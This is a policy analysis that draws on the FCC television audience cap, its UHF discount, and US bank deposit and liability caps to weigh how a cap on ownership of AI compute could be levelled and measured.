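The television figure came from a bargain in which the size of two companies seems to have been decisive. In June 2003 the FCC raised the cap from 35% to 45%, and many members of Congress wanted to reverse the decision. Viacom, the owner of CBS, already had 39 stations reaching 39% of households, and News Corp.'s Fox group had 37 reaching about 38%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Media Owners May Have to Sell*. A return to 35% would have forced each company to sell at least one station, according to TVTechnology's *Caps Magic Number*.

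The House passed a provision to block the higher limit for a year. President Bush's aides threatened that he would veto the spending bill that would restore 35%, and Senator Ted Stevens, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, backed down. According to Gomez, Stevens and Tom DeLay, then the House majority leader, negotiated the final compromise. As TVWeek explained, those who wanted 35% had to accept 39%, but the new cap was permanent, whereas their own provisions would have lapsed after a year.

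The National Association of Broadcasters had been the strongest supporter of 35%, but it endorsed the deal. Rupert Murdoch, the head of News Corp., more or less endorsed it too, saying that 39% "suits us just fine" (Next TV, *Feds' Deal Sets Station Cap at 39%*). But Gene Kimmelman of Consumers Union, which had opposed the FCC's decision, called it a "backroom deal" to let the two largest networks keep all their stations (PBS, 2003).

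Observers at the time drew the same conclusion. The European Audiovisual Observatory described 39% as "just enough" for Viacom and Fox to keep what they had. The evidence is circumstantial but strong. Splitting the difference between 35% and 45% would have produced a 40% cap, but negotiators settled on the reach of the largest owner.

The deal let Viacom and News Corp. keep their stations but left them almost no room to buy more, as the Los Angeles Times' *Deal on TV Cap Fractures Coalition* pointed out. Their smaller rivals could still expand. NBC's reach was 34% and ABC's was 24%, so under the 39% cap they could add five and fifteen percentage points respectively.

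A 39% cap guarantees at least three owners and an index no higher than 3,526 only if the owners' shares add up to 100%. Audience reach can add up to more, because a household in a city with stations from CBS, Fox, NBC and ABC counts towards the reach of all four, whether or not it watches them. In 2003 the reach of those four owners added up to 135%.

Treating reach as market share gives a misleading measure of concentration. The squares of the four figures add up to 4,697, which would indicate a very concentrated industry, and each additional owner would raise the total. Seven owners at 39% would score 10,647, more than a monopoly's 10,000, even though viewers would have more owners to choose from.

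Market share was much lower. Viacom owned 2.9% of the 1,340 commercial stations in the United States in March 2003, according to Broadcaster Magazine's *FCC sets new media ownership rules*. That figure understates its importance, because its stations were on average in larger markets. Share of viewing would be a better measure. If Viacom's stations had attracted a tenth of all viewing in every market they served, its national share would have been 3.9%.

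A limit on reach is therefore compatible with very different markets. Three owners could divide the country among themselves, each as the only broadcaster in its third, and all would be under 39%. Or ten owners could all have stations in the same big cities, where viewers would have ten to choose from, and all be exactly at the limit. The television cap restricts how much of the country one owner can speak to, which may be worth doing for its own sake, but it does not guarantee any number of rivals. (The discount for UHF stations loosens even the limit on reach.)

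### Choosing a level for compute

Someone could use the arithmetic for shares directly to justify a compute cap by the number of rivals. A 25% cap on ownership would guarantee at least four owners, and a 10% cap at least ten, but only if the regulator assigns each chip to one company. If Microsoft owns chips that OpenAI rents, and the regulator counts them towards both companies' totals, the shares will add up to more than 100%, as they do for television.

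The concentration index would currently give such a cap only modest support. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 imply an index of about 1,200 to 1,350 for ownership of the world's AI compute, assuming that no other owner was larger than Oracle. That is moderately concentrated under the guidelines of the 1990s, and close to the 1,343 that the FCC calculated for a mobile market in which every licence went to a different company. Supporters of a cap would have to argue either that the market would become much more concentrated without one, as the FCC did in 1996, or that ownership is the wrong measure because the developers of the most advanced models rent much of their compute.

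A cap based on the largest current holder's share would follow the television example. With Google at about 25%, a cap of 26% would not force anyone to sell. It would stop Google from growing faster than the industry and leave Microsoft, at 17%, free to increase its share by half. Google might accept such a cap, as Murdoch accepted his, because the alternative could be worse.

The estimates are too rough to support a cap set so close to Google's share. The range for Google's own chips alone was equivalent to seven percentage points of the world total, so nobody could be sure that Google was under 26%. A fixed cap of 5.5 million H100-equivalents would also have been just above Google's holdings, but it would equal only about 14% of the world total if that total doubled.

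An agency would also find it hard to defend a level of this kind in court. The *Cincinnati Bell* judges wanted evidence that the restriction served its purpose, and Google's 25% share is not evidence that harm begins at 26%. Congress could set a level without giving such evidence, as it did in 2004.

In a political bargain, the level would depend on who took part. Cloud companies would want a limit high enough to let them keep building, and chipmakers would not want to lose their largest customers. Developers that rent their compute might support a strict limit on ownership if it did not restrict their own use, though they would worry about whether their suppliers could meet their demand. As with the television cap, the parties could settle on a figure without agreeing on its purpose. That would make a cap easier to pass, but later officials would have little basis for deciding whether the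 figure was still right.

A cap on AI compute would do little if it were set like the cap Congress chose for deposits, at a round number far above every company's present share. A cap that left Google as much room as Congress left BankAmerica would be about 68%, which would allow two companies to own all the world's AI compute.

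## What is counted towards the limit

An owner could reach 78% of American households under the 39% television cap because the FCC counted only half the households in a market if the owner's station there used the UHF band. This "UHF discount" had a good technical basis when the FCC introduced it in 1985. It lost that basis in 2009 but has stayed in force since, apart from a few months, and will end only when the cap does.

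### Why UHF stations counted half

American television stations use two ranges of frequencies, VHF (channels 2 to 13) and UHF (channel 14 and above). Analogue UHF signals faded faster with distance than VHF signals. A trade group for local stations put the typical range at 72 to 76 miles for VHF and 44 miles for UHF, according to the FCC's *Broadcast Television National Ownership Rules* (1996). Silver King, a station owner, gave the example of a UHF station in Phoenix. To compete with a VHF rival's signal, the station would have to buy a $900,000 transmitter and increase its annual spending on power from $60,000 to $300,000, and it would still reach fewer viewers.

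When the FCC raised the limit to seven stations in 1954, it required at least two of them to be UHF, to encourage use of the band. The twelve-station limit of 1984 did not distinguish UHF from other stations. Two broadcasters and the film studios' association then asked for an audience limit with an extra allowance for UHF, and the FCC agreed in 1985.

Let $V$ be the percentage of national households in markets where an owner has a VHF station, and $U$ the percentage in markets where it has only UHF stations. No market counts twice, so

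$$\text{counted reach} = V + \tfrac{1}{2}U$$

An owner with only UHF stations reaches the 39% limit when those stations reach 78% of US television homes. Next TV's *FCC UHF Proposal Ponders VHF Discount* reported that New York had 7,387,810 television homes in 2012. A VHF station there added all of them to its owner's total, while a UHF station added half, or 3,693,905.

Half was a rough figure even in 1985. A signal that travels 44 miles instead of 74 covers only about 35% of the area, but many people live close to the transmitter. Cable also carried UHF and VHF stations equally well. About 60% of households then relied entirely on an aerial, according to the repeal order that the FCC published in the Federal Register (2016). If a UHF station reached half of those households and all the others, it reached 70% of its market. By 2016 only 11.5% of households relied on an aerial, and the same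 calculation gives 94%. The discount would therefore have become far too generous even if UHF signals had never improved. (This assumes that cable companies carried every station, which UHF owners could not take for granted in the 1990s.)

One broadcaster, Cedar Rapids Television Company, warned the FCC in the mid-1990s that new networks could use the UHF discount to "subvert" the cap and reach twice the audience of owners with mostly VHF stations. Nearly everyone else who commented wanted to keep the discount. Some evidence supported them. In 1993, independent VHF stations earned pre-tax profits of $14.3 million, while independent UHF stations earned only $1.5 million. The FCC put off the decision to a review planned for 1998. It completed that review in 2000 and kept the discount.

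### The switch to digital

In June 2009 the last full-power stations stopped broadcasting in analogue. Digital television works better on UHF, because household electrical devices interfere more with VHF signals, which also need a larger aerial. Over 200 stations, about 15% of the commercial total, moved from VHF to UHF. Each move halved the number of households that counted towards the owner's limit, although the station reached as many people as before.

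Fox owned 27 stations before and after the switch. Five of them, all in the ten largest markets, moved to UHF. The order in the Federal Register gives the effect:

| | Actual reach | Counted reach |
|---|---|---|
| **2009, before the switch** | 37.22% | 31.20% |
| **2010, after the switch** | 37.10% | 24.75% |

Fox's room under the cap grew from 7.8 to 14.25 percentage points, though it sold no stations. By buying only UHF stations in new markets, it could have reached about 66% of households, compared with about 53% under its 2009 count.

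In 2000 the FCC predicted that digital television would make the UHF discount unnecessary, and in 2003 it planned to withdraw the discount from stations owned by the four largest networks as each market switched to digital. Congress superseded that plan when it set the cap at 39%. Even the National Association of Broadcasters told the FCC in 2004 that a station that moved to UHF and kept its old coverage should not give its owner extra room under the cap, according to the *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Mignon L. Clyburn* (2017).

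The FCC abolished the discount in August 2016. It let existing groups keep their stations, including a group that reached nearly 65% of households, but anyone who bought such a group would have to comply with the cap.

The following April, a new FCC majority restored the discount. It argued that the discount and the cap were "inextricably linked", and that the earlier commissioners had tightened the cap without asking whether a tighter one was justified. It did not dispute that the discount no longer had a technical basis.

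That argument is partly right, because changing how a regulator counts changes the limit. But it applies equally to 2009, when the move to digital accidentally loosened the cap for Fox and others and no one asked whether a looser cap was justified. Restoring the discount kept that looser cap in place.

Station owners expected to benefit from the discount's return. Clyburn quotes Sinclair, which had told investors that the change would expand its ability to buy stations, and the head of Nexstar, who expected it to be "very helpful to growing our scale". A court dismissed a challenge to the discount's return in 2018 because the groups that brought it lacked standing, the right to sue.

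In 2017 the FCC promised to review the cap and the discount together. The review ended in 2026 with the vote to repeal the cap. In the July draft of that decision, the FCC reasoned that owners could already reach 78% of households, so repeal would not be a "radical departure". The outdated discount had made that reach possible under the cap, so it helped to justify the repeal.

### Nexstar and Tegna

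Nexstar, the largest owner of local stations, agreed in August 2025 to buy its rival Tegna. The combined group would cover 80% of American television households, according to TV Technology's *Nexstar Media Group to Acquire Tegna for $6.2 Billion*. For the purposes of the cap, the companies put this share at 54.5%, according to the FCC's *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of TEGNA Inc* (2026).

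If the discount explains the whole difference, the group has only UHF stations in markets with 51% of households and a VHF station in markets with another 29%:

$$29 + \tfrac{1}{2}(51) = 54.5$$

The true split may differ because the 80% includes stations owned by Nexstar's partners, and the FCC may not have counted all of them as Nexstar's.

According to *Petition to Deny of Public Interest Petitioners* (Leanza, Bergmayer and colleagues, 2025), Nexstar was already at the 39% limit before the deal, so it needed a waiver even with the discount. The combined group was 15.5 points over the limit with the discount and about 41 points over without it.

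### Deposits and other debts

The deposit cap also depends on what regulators count. They add up the American deposits of the buyer, its target and their affiliated banks and savings institutions, then divide by the deposits of all federally insured banks and savings institutions. The totals include the part of a large account above the insurance limit. They exclude credit unions, which have a separate insurer, and most deposits at American banks' foreign branches. Credit unions hold roughly $2 trillion in deposits, compared with roughly $18 trillion at insured banks, so counting them would reduce a 10% share to about 9%.

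The deposit measure also leaves out a much larger category, the money that financial companies borrow in other ways, such as by selling bonds or taking short-term loans from investors. Lehman Brothers owed over $600 billion when it collapsed in September 2008, and only a small part of that was deposits. It was one of the most dangerous companies in American finance, yet it was tiny by the measure Congress had chosen in 1994. A bank near the deposit cap could also keep growing by borrowing from investors, who may withdraw their money faster than insured depositors would.

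Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 with a second limit. A financial company may not buy another if the combined company would have over 10% of the liabilities, or debts, of all financial companies. For a bank, the act does not take this figure straight from the accounts. It uses

$$\text{liabilities} = \text{risk-weighted assets} - \text{regulatory capital}$$

Regulatory capital is, broadly, money from shareholders and similar sources that can absorb losses. Regulators calculate risk-weighted assets by multiplying each asset's value by a percentage that reflects its supposed risk. This percentage is usually 0% for US government bonds, 50% for ordinary home mortgages and 100% for business loans.

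Suppose a bank has $500 billion of government bonds, $500 billion of mortgages, $1 trillion of business loans and $150 billion of capital. Its risk-weighted assets are $1.25 trillion, so its liabilities under the act are $1.1 trillion, although it owes about $1.85 trillion. If it replaces $200 billion of business loans with government bonds, its liabilities under the act fall to $900 billion, but it still owes the same amount.

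Weighting assets by risk makes sense if the aim is to limit risk, since a bank that holds mostly government bonds is less likely to fail. But the measure is accurate only if the weights are. Before the 2008 crisis, regulators gave top-rated mortgage securities a weight of 20%, and many of those securities then lost much of their value.

### A megahertz is not always a megahertz

The 45 MHz spectrum cap treated all the frequencies it covered alike. The older cellular licences were at around 850 MHz and the new PCS licences at around 1,900 MHz. Lower frequencies generally travel farther and pass through walls more easily. If using low frequencies doubles a mast's range, the mast covers four times the area, and a company needs only a quarter as many to serve a rural county.

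In a city, companies need many masts anyway to handle the traffic, so a wide block of higher frequencies may be more useful than a narrow block of low ones. No single exchange rate between high and low frequencies is right everywhere.

By 2014 the FCC no longer had a cap. It used a spectrum screen, a level of holdings above which it examined a deal more closely. AT&T and Verizon held most of the spectrum below 1 GHz, and that year the FCC decided to consider this spectrum separately as well as in the total. If a deal left one company with more than about a third of it in an area, the FCC would give extra weight to the possible harm.

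Suppose an area has 130 MHz of spectrum below 1 GHz and 450 MHz above it. A company with 60 MHz of each has 21% of the total but 46% of the low frequencies. By counting the low frequencies separately, the FCC can see this concentration without having to decide how many megahertz of high-frequency spectrum are worth one megahertz of low-frequency spectrum.

The FCC's next big auction of low frequencies, which began in 2016, sold channels from the upper part of the UHF television band. The FCC had counted these frequencies at half for television owners, but they were now among those it watched most closely for phone companies.

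### One fleet, four measures

A regulator would face similar choices with compute. Suppose a country has a million AI chips, and one company owns 100,000 of them, all Nvidia B200s. Other companies own 900,000 H100s, an older model. Nvidia's specifications give roughly these peak figures for each chip, along with those for the H20, a model that Nvidia designed for China:

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | 4-bit operations per second | Memory bandwidth |
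|---|---|---|---|
| **H100** | 990 trillion | 1,980 trillion | 3.35 terabytes per second |
| **B200** | 2,250 trillion | 9,000 trillion | 8 terabytes per second |
| **H20** | 148 trillion | 296 trillion | 4 terabytes per second |

Precision is the number of bits, or binary digits, that a chip uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes its calculations faster but less exact. The H100 and H20 have no special circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so the table gives their 8-bit speed. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read from or write to its memory.

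The company's share of the country's compute depends heavily on the unit. The last column shows its share if its 100,000 chips were H20s instead:

| Unit | Share with B200s | Share with H20s |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | 10% | 10% |
| **16-bit operations per second** | 20% | 1.6% |
| **4-bit operations per second** | 34% | 1.6% |
| **Memory bandwidth** | 21% | 12% |

Under a 15% cap, the company with B200s would be well within the limit if its share were measured by number of chips, but at more than twice the limit if measured by 4-bit speed.

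Each of these units has some merit. Training depends mostly on operations per second, at whatever precision the developer uses. Memory speed matters more when a finished model writes text, because the chip must reread the model for each new word or part of a word. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read that about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times, so the H20 can answer a single user slightly faster despite its much slower arithmetic. The H100 is faster when serving many users at once, because each reading of the model then serves all of them and arithmetic speed matters more.

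American export controls restricted chips mainly by their processing speed, so Nvidia built the H20, which was slow enough to sell to China but had plenty of memory bandwidth. Officials found, as Congress had in 2010, that one measure was not enough. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 or any chip that matched its bandwidth.

Barnett's example of a hardware cap has the same weakness. A developer limited to the computing speed of five H100s could instead own sixteen A100s, the previous model, and have nearly twice the memory bandwidth.

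Even peak speed needs a definition. Nvidia often advertises figures twice as high as those above, which assume that the chip can skip half the numbers in a calculation because they are zero. If a rule did not specify which figure to use, a company could halve its official total by reporting the lower one, much as broadcasters could count only half the households in a UHF station's market towards the national audience cap.

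### Counting the work instead

A regulator could instead count the operations that a company performs, but would then have to decide which ones belong to a model. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* explain how Aguirre would count towards his limit of $10^{27}$ FLOP on training. He includes data preparation, later fine-tuning and, where a small model learns from a larger one's output, the training of the larger model. If a developer uses $10^{26}$ FLOP to train a large model and then $10^{24}$ to train a small one that copies it, the small model counts as $1.01 \times 10^{26}$, so the developer can't get around the limit by leaving out the large model's training.

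But Aguirre leaves out models that people train and then discard on their own judgment. A company could train 100 models at $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP each and keep the best. It would have used $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, fifty times the limit, but the model it kept would count as only half the limit. That may be acceptable for a rule about dangerous models, since the discarded ones never reach anyone, but it would greatly understate how much compute one company controls.

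### Which unit would age worst

A limit on the number of chips would probably go out of date first. It has the same defect as the old limit on the number of television stations, because the largest companies could switch to faster chips without increasing their count.

Counting operations per second at a fixed precision would stay useful for longer but could fail much as the UHF discount did. Developers have already moved some training from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's B300, the successor to the B200, is about 50% faster at 4 bits but no faster at 16. A regulator that still measured 16-bit speed would count the two chips as equal.

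A table of official conversion rates would carry the same danger. Epoch AI measures compute in "H100-equivalents", which work well for research because its analysts can revise the rates at any time. A regulation that counted one B200 as 2.3 H100s would lock in a technical judgment from one year, like the rule that counted one UHF household as half a VHF household. Companies would then choose chips to suit the table and resist any correction that made their fleets look larger.

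Better algorithms would affect a quantity cap more directly than a share cap. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, after five years a fixed amount of compute could do what once took 243 times as much. *Keep the Future Human* proposes letting an international agency lower the limit to compensate. A share cap would not need that adjustment if all companies had equally good methods, but a company with a secret improvement would be more powerful than its share suggested. If new methods made memory the main constraint on training, shares of operations per second would measure the wrong resource for every company.

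One protection, suggested by the bank rules, is to apply the cap to several units at once. If no company could hold more than 25% of the country's chips, of its operations at either precision or of its memory bandwidth, there would have to be at least four owners by every measure. The company with B200s would exceed the cap on 4-bit operations alone. Such a cap would be stricter for companies with specialised chips, but they would gain little by switching to whichever kind of chip the regulator had undervalued.

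Another protection is to make the unit expire unless the regulator renews it. The UHF discount survived partly because ending it required a majority vote of the commissioners, which its beneficiaries needed only to delay. But regulators can cancel an expiry date. In 1984 the FCC set the twelve-station limit to lapse after six years, and a year later it removed that provision.

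## Growth by purchase and growth from within

JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America each hold roughly $2 trillion in American deposits, or about 11% of the national total, while Wells Fargo holds about 8%. The two larger banks exceed 10% without breaking the deposit cap, because it restricts which banks a bank may buy and has never limited how much money customers may deposit.

### What sets off the cap

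Congress told the Federal Reserve in 1994 to refuse an interstate purchase if the buyer already controls more than 10% of deposits or would do so after the deal. A bank that already has more than 10% therefore can't buy any healthy bank in another state, even one with a single branch.

The clause covers the purchase of a bank or of "all or substantially all" of a bank's assets. Without the wording on assets, a buyer could have avoided the clause by buying the whole business and leaving the company behind as a shell.

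In a statement on Wells Fargo's purchase of Wachovia, the Federal Reserve (2009) named two kinds of growth that the cap does not restrict. A company may pass 10% "through internal growth and effective competition for deposits", and it may buy banks that operate only in its home state. A company's home state is where its banks had the most deposits in July 1966 or when it became a bank holding company, whichever was later. Wells Fargo has its headquarters in San Francisco, but its home state under this rule is Minnesota. The home-state exemption is of little use to a large bank, because the Federal Reserve treats a target as located in every state where it has a branch.

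The freedom to grow from within is very valuable. A bank can raise its interest rates, advertise, improve its app or open branches in new cities. JPMorgan entered many states by opening branches, and by 2021 it had branches in all 48 contiguous states. It needed a regulator's permission for each branch, but the deposit cap doesn't apply to new branches.

The usual reason for treating the two kinds of growth differently is that a bank has to offer customers something to win their deposits, whereas in a merger it gains another bank's customers without asking them. That makes sense if the aim is competition. It makes much less sense if the aim is to keep any bank from having too much political power or becoming too large to fail safely, because a bank with 12% of deposits is equally large however it grew.

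### Bank of America reaches 10%

Eight of the ten largest banks in the 1994 ranking that Brookings printed are now part of three companies. NationsBank bought BankAmerica in 1998 and took the Bank of America name. Chemical Bank merged with Chase Manhattan and later with J.P. Morgan, and the combined company bought Bank One, the successor to Banc One, in 2004. Wells Fargo bought First Interstate in 1996 and merged with Norwest in 1998. In 2008 it bought Wachovia, which included the former First Union.

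Bank of America was the first to run into the cap:

| Date | Event | Share of national deposits afterwards | Did the cap apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1998** | NationsBank and BankAmerica merge | 8.1% | Yes |
| **2004** | Purchase of FleetBoston | Under 10% | Yes |
| **Start of 2006** | Purchase of MBNA | 9.7% | Yes |
| **2007** | Purchase of LaSalle | 9.88% | Yes |
| **End of 2007** | Growth in its own deposits | 10.04% | No |
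| **2008, approved in June** | Purchase of Countrywide | 10.91% | No |
| **2008, approved in November** | Purchase of Merrill Lynch | 11.9% | No |

NationsBank and BankAmerica together held 6.4% of US deposits in 1994. When they merged in 1998, the new company would hold 8.1% and have about 4,800 branches in 27 states, according to the Federal Reserve's *Order Approving the Merger of Bank Holding Companies* (1998). More than 1,600 people and organisations commented on the deal, many of them fearing higher fees or less lending to small businesses. The cap did not prevent the merger, because the company's share was still almost two percentage points below it.

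Bank of America used much of that room to buy FleetBoston, a large New England bank, in a deal that the Federal Reserve (2004) approved in March 2004. The approval order also set out a method for calculating a buyer's share, which the Federal Reserve kept using for later deals. The method of calculation had mattered less when no bank was close to the limit, but from 2004 a small change in the definition of a deposit could decide whether Bank of America was allowed to make a purchase.

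Bank of America next bought the credit card company MBNA. CU Times' *Federal Reserve Approves MBNA/Bank of America Merger* (2006) reported that the purchase would leave the bank at 9.7%, 0.3 percentage points under the cap.

Its share of the country's deposits then fell, which gave the bank room for one more purchase. The Federal Reserve's *Order Approving the Acquisition of a Bank Holding Company* (2007) records that by June 2007 the bank held $615.4 billion of $6.828 trillion, or 9.01%. Buying LaSalle, a Chicago bank whose parent had $59.1 billion in deposits, took it to 9.88%. The combined bank would hold $674.5 billion, $8.3 billion below the cap, which was then equivalent to $682.8 billion.

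Six months later, at the end of 2007, Bank of America was over the cap, with $711.7 billion in deposits, or 10.04% of the national total. On these figures, its deposits had grown by about 5.5% in that time, while the national total had grown by about 3.8%. No regulator had to approve that growth, and Bank of America didn't have to give any of it back, but it could no longer buy a healthy bank in another state.

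### Savings institutions and the definition of a bank

The following year, Bank of America bought two institutions with almost $140 billion in combined deposits. The cap did not stop either purchase because the 1994 clause applied only to buying a "bank", and neither institution counted as one.

Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage servicer (a company that collects borrowers' payments), owned a savings association. Savings associations traditionally took savings and made home loans, and they had their own kind of charter and, at that time, their own federal supervisor. Their deposits counted towards their owner's share, but the cap did not apply to buying one, as the Federal Reserve explained in a footnote.

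Around 770 people and organisations commented on Bank of America's purchase of Countrywide, and many argued that it would break the cap. The Federal Reserve's *Order Approving the Acquisition of a Savings Association and Other Nonbanking Activities* (2008) approved the purchase, although it would raise Bank of America's share from 10.04% to 10.91%. The cap did not apply because Countrywide's bank, which had been a commercial bank in 2004, had later converted to a savings bank. If it had kept its old charter, the cap would have blocked the deal unless the Federal Reserve had found the bank to be in danger of default.

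The Federal Reserve still had to apply a general test, weighing the public benefits of the purchase against harms such as "undue concentration of resources". It decided that such harms were unlikely. The comparison is useful because the same agency was looking at the same buyer in the same year. The general standard let it approve a purchase that it would have had to refuse under the fixed limit.

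When Bank of America bought the investment bank Merrill Lynch, its share of deposits rose from 10.8% to 11.9%. Merrill owned a savings bank and an industrial loan company, a kind of lender that some states, especially Utah, allow commercial companies to own. The Federal Reserve's *Order Approving the Acquisition of a Savings Association* (2009) again found that neither institution was a "bank" for the purposes of the deposit cap, so the cap did not block the purchase. It added that their deposits would count if Bank of America later applied to buy a bank, and so could block that purchase.

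Two years earlier, Litan had warned in his Brookings essay that the cap would push large American banks into other financial businesses and abroad. Bank of America's purchases of a mortgage company and an investment bank fit that prediction. But both companies were for sale because of the mortgage crisis, and Bank of America might have bought them even if it had been free to buy more banks.

### Wells Fargo and the moving total

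Wachovia was an ordinary commercial bank with branches in 21 states, so the cap did apply when Wells Fargo agreed to buy it in October 2008. The latest complete figures were for the end of June, when Wells Fargo had $298.2 billion in deposits and Wachovia had $429.6 billion. Together they had 10.116% of the national total of $7.195 trillion.

The Federal Reserve approved the purchase within days, without the usual public notice. It reasoned that the legal limit applies to the buyer's share when the deal is completed, and that the June figures were out of date. The two banks reported $731.1 billion in deposits at the end of September. For that to be no more than 10% of the national total, deposits across the country had to have reached at least $7.311 trillion, 1.62% more than in June. A Federal Reserve survey of commercial banks showed growth of about 3.9%, which would have put the combined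 share at about 9.8%.

Wells Fargo also promised to shed any excess deposits by the end of the year if the final September figures put it over the limit. If national deposits had not grown, it would have had to give up about $11.6 billion, or 1.6% of its deposits. Litan had read the 1994 act as barring a bank from getting under the cap by selling branches as part of a merger. The Federal Reserve avoided this problem by first finding that the deal complied, then accepting the promise as a safeguard.

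American Banker's *For Fed, Deposit Cap is No Barrier for Wells Deal* presented the decision as regulators becoming creative in hard times. The arithmetic was reasonable, and the wording of the statute supports it. But the panic that made the merger urgent had also led investors to move money from money market funds into banks. This helped raise total national deposits, which made room for the merger under the cap.

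ILSR says instead that Wells Fargo went past the cap through a loophole for failing banks. The Federal Reserve described Wachovia as weakened but did not rely on that exception. The exception covers purchases made with FDIC assistance, so it would have covered an earlier plan for Citigroup to buy much of Wachovia. Wells Fargo needed no such assistance, so its purchase had to fit under the 10% cap.

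### JPMorgan and the exception for failing banks

JPMorgan's two rescues in 2008 did not require any change in how the cap was calculated. Bear Stearns, which it agreed to buy in March, was an investment bank with few deposits. Washington Mutual had about $188 billion in deposits, 2.6% of the national total, when regulators closed it in September and the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan. But it was a savings association and had already failed, and either fact would have exempted the purchase from the cap.

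The exception for banks in default, or in danger of it, lifts both the national limit and the state limits. When a bank fails, the FDIC has little time to find a buyer and generally has to choose the solution that costs its insurance fund least. The largest banks can absorb a big failed bank most easily, so they may be able to offer the best price. If the cap excluded them, the FDIC might have to pay more or break up the failed bank.

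Depositors withdrew large sums from First Republic, a San Francisco bank, after two other banks failed in March 2023. Regulators closed it on 1 May, and the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan the same day. First Republic had reported about $104 billion in deposits in mid-April, a little over half a per cent of the national total. JPMorgan already held more than 10% of national deposits, so it could not have bought First Republic while the bank was healthy.

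The exception is easy to defend in each case, but it doesn't require the buyer to sell branches or shed deposits once the emergency is over. A temporary problem at one bank can therefore make another permanently larger. Since the buyers are often the largest banks, the exception adds to the concentration that the cap is supposed to limit. Congress could have allowed the purchase and given the buyer, say, five years to return to its earlier share. Wells Fargo's 2008 promise was a much smaller version of that idea.

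### The repairs of 2010

Congress closed the gap for savings institutions in section 623 of the Dodd-Frank Act. The cap now applies when a bank, a bank holding company or a savings and loan holding company wants to buy any insured depository institution with a different home state. To repeat the Countrywide or Merrill purchases, Bank of America would need to be under 10% or rely on the exception for failing institutions.

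Section 622's 10% limit on liabilities covers the purchase of almost any company, not only banks. But it too applies only to mergers and acquisitions, so a company may exceed 10% by borrowing more.

The Federal Reserve's *Concentration Limits on Large Financial Companies* (2014), which took effect in January 2015, sets out the details. The Federal Reserve publishes the national total every year, normally as a two-year average, which makes one unusual quarter less likely to decide a case. The rule makes exceptions for failing institutions, purchases with FDIC assistance and very small deals. A company over the limit may make acquisitions that add no more than $100 million to its liabilities in twelve months without asking for special consent. For a bank with $2 trillion in deposits, that amount equals 0.005% of deposits.

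Other choices in the rule had more effect. An early draft would have let companies over the limit continue with merchant banking, in which a bank buys a stake in an ordinary business as an investment. The final version does not let them acquire control of a company this way (Federal Reserve, 2014). The draft would also have required a company with 8% of liabilities to give notice before each acquisition, which would have provided an early warning, but the Federal Reserve dropped that requirement after objections. The limit does not apply to insurers and stockbrokers that own no insured bank, unless a council of federal regulators has singled them out for supervision.

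The same council studied the limit before the rule was written and expected it to make the financial system safer by discouraging the largest mergers. It expected little or no effect on moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. It also worried that the limit could treat American and foreign buyers differently, and so leave more of the largest financial firms under foreign ownership.

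Some senators wanted to go much further. During the Dodd-Frank debate, Sherrod Brown of Ohio proposed capping each bank's non-deposit debts at 3% of GDP. Any bank over the cap would have had to shrink, whether it had grown by acquisition or on its own. The amendment failed with 33 votes. In 2012 Brown introduced a bill that would also have turned the deposit cap into a limit on holdings, barring any bank from holding more than 10% of deposits for any reason. According to ILSR, the bill as a whole would have forced the four largest banks to shrink.

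Even after the repairs, the cap doesn't limit internal growth, but it does seem to have prevented some acquisitions. Neither Bank of America nor JPMorgan has bought a large, healthy American bank since 2008, which is what the law intended for banks of their size. Regulators might have discouraged such purchases anyway, so the cap may not be the only reason.

### A limit that did stop growth

The Federal Reserve has also shown that it can hold a bank to a fixed size. In February 2018 it ordered Wells Fargo to keep its total assets at or below their end-of-2017 level of about $1.95 trillion. A bank's assets are mostly loans, securities and cash, and new deposits add to them, so a limit on assets also restricts deposits.

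The limit, usually called the asset cap, was a response to misconduct at Wells Fargo, where employees had opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Janet Yellen, who chaired the Federal Reserve, said the Fed could not tolerate "pervasive and persistent misconduct" and would not let the bank expand until it could do so safely, according to InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo shakes off last Fed consent order after decade-long regulatory cleanup*. The asset cap applied only to Wells Fargo, which could get it lifted by improving its conduct, whereas a bank that reaches the deposit cap has done nothing wrong and has no reforms to make.

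Wells Fargo could still enter any business and accept any customer. It only had to make room, for example by selling loans or letting other deposits go. This gave its managers a reason to drop the least profitable business first. Company accounts show how different its growth was from that of its two larger rivals:

| Total assets | End of 2017 | End of 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wells Fargo** | $1.95 trillion | $1.93 trillion | −1% |
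| **Bank of America** | $2.28 trillion | $3.26 trillion | +43% |
| **JPMorgan Chase** | $2.53 trillion | $4.00 trillion | +58% |

Part of JPMorgan's increase came from First Republic, which had about $229 billion in assets shortly before it failed. Most of the rest was internal growth, including the surge in deposits during the pandemic. Wells Fargo might have grown more slowly than its rivals even without the asset cap, because the scandal had damaged its reputation. Still, it is hard to explain without the cap why the bank stayed almost exactly the same size for seven years.

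Like other quantity caps, the asset cap became stricter over time. American consumer prices rose by about 30% while it was in force, so a bank with $1.95 trillion in assets in 2025 was almost a quarter smaller in real terms than one with the same amount at the end of 2017.

Within weeks, the pandemic made the limit an obstacle to emergency lending. In April 2020 the government began to guarantee emergency loans to small businesses, and Wells Fargo announced after the first weekend that it had already reached the $10 billion it was prepared to lend. The Federal Reserve then agreed not to count loans under that programme, or under a second one for mid-sized companies, towards the limit. Dodd Frank Update reported that the Fed insisted the restriction applied to the balance sheet as a whole and had never forbidden any particular activity. That was correct, but a bank at its limit can make new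 loans only by giving up other assets, and there was no time to do that in an emergency.

The Federal Reserve lifted the asset cap in June 2025. According to Wilson (2025), the conditions included a more effective board, better programmes for compliance and operational risk, and an independent firm's review of this work. Federal Reserve staff also did their own reviews. The rest of the 2018 order ended some months later.

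The Wells Fargo case shows that a limit on internal growth is workable in banking. Wells Fargo reported its assets every quarter, supervisors already had staff inside the bank, and the Federal Reserve had strong powers to punish a breach. Such a limit would be harder to defend for a company that had behaved well, and deciding when to end it would be harder still.

### Compute grows by building

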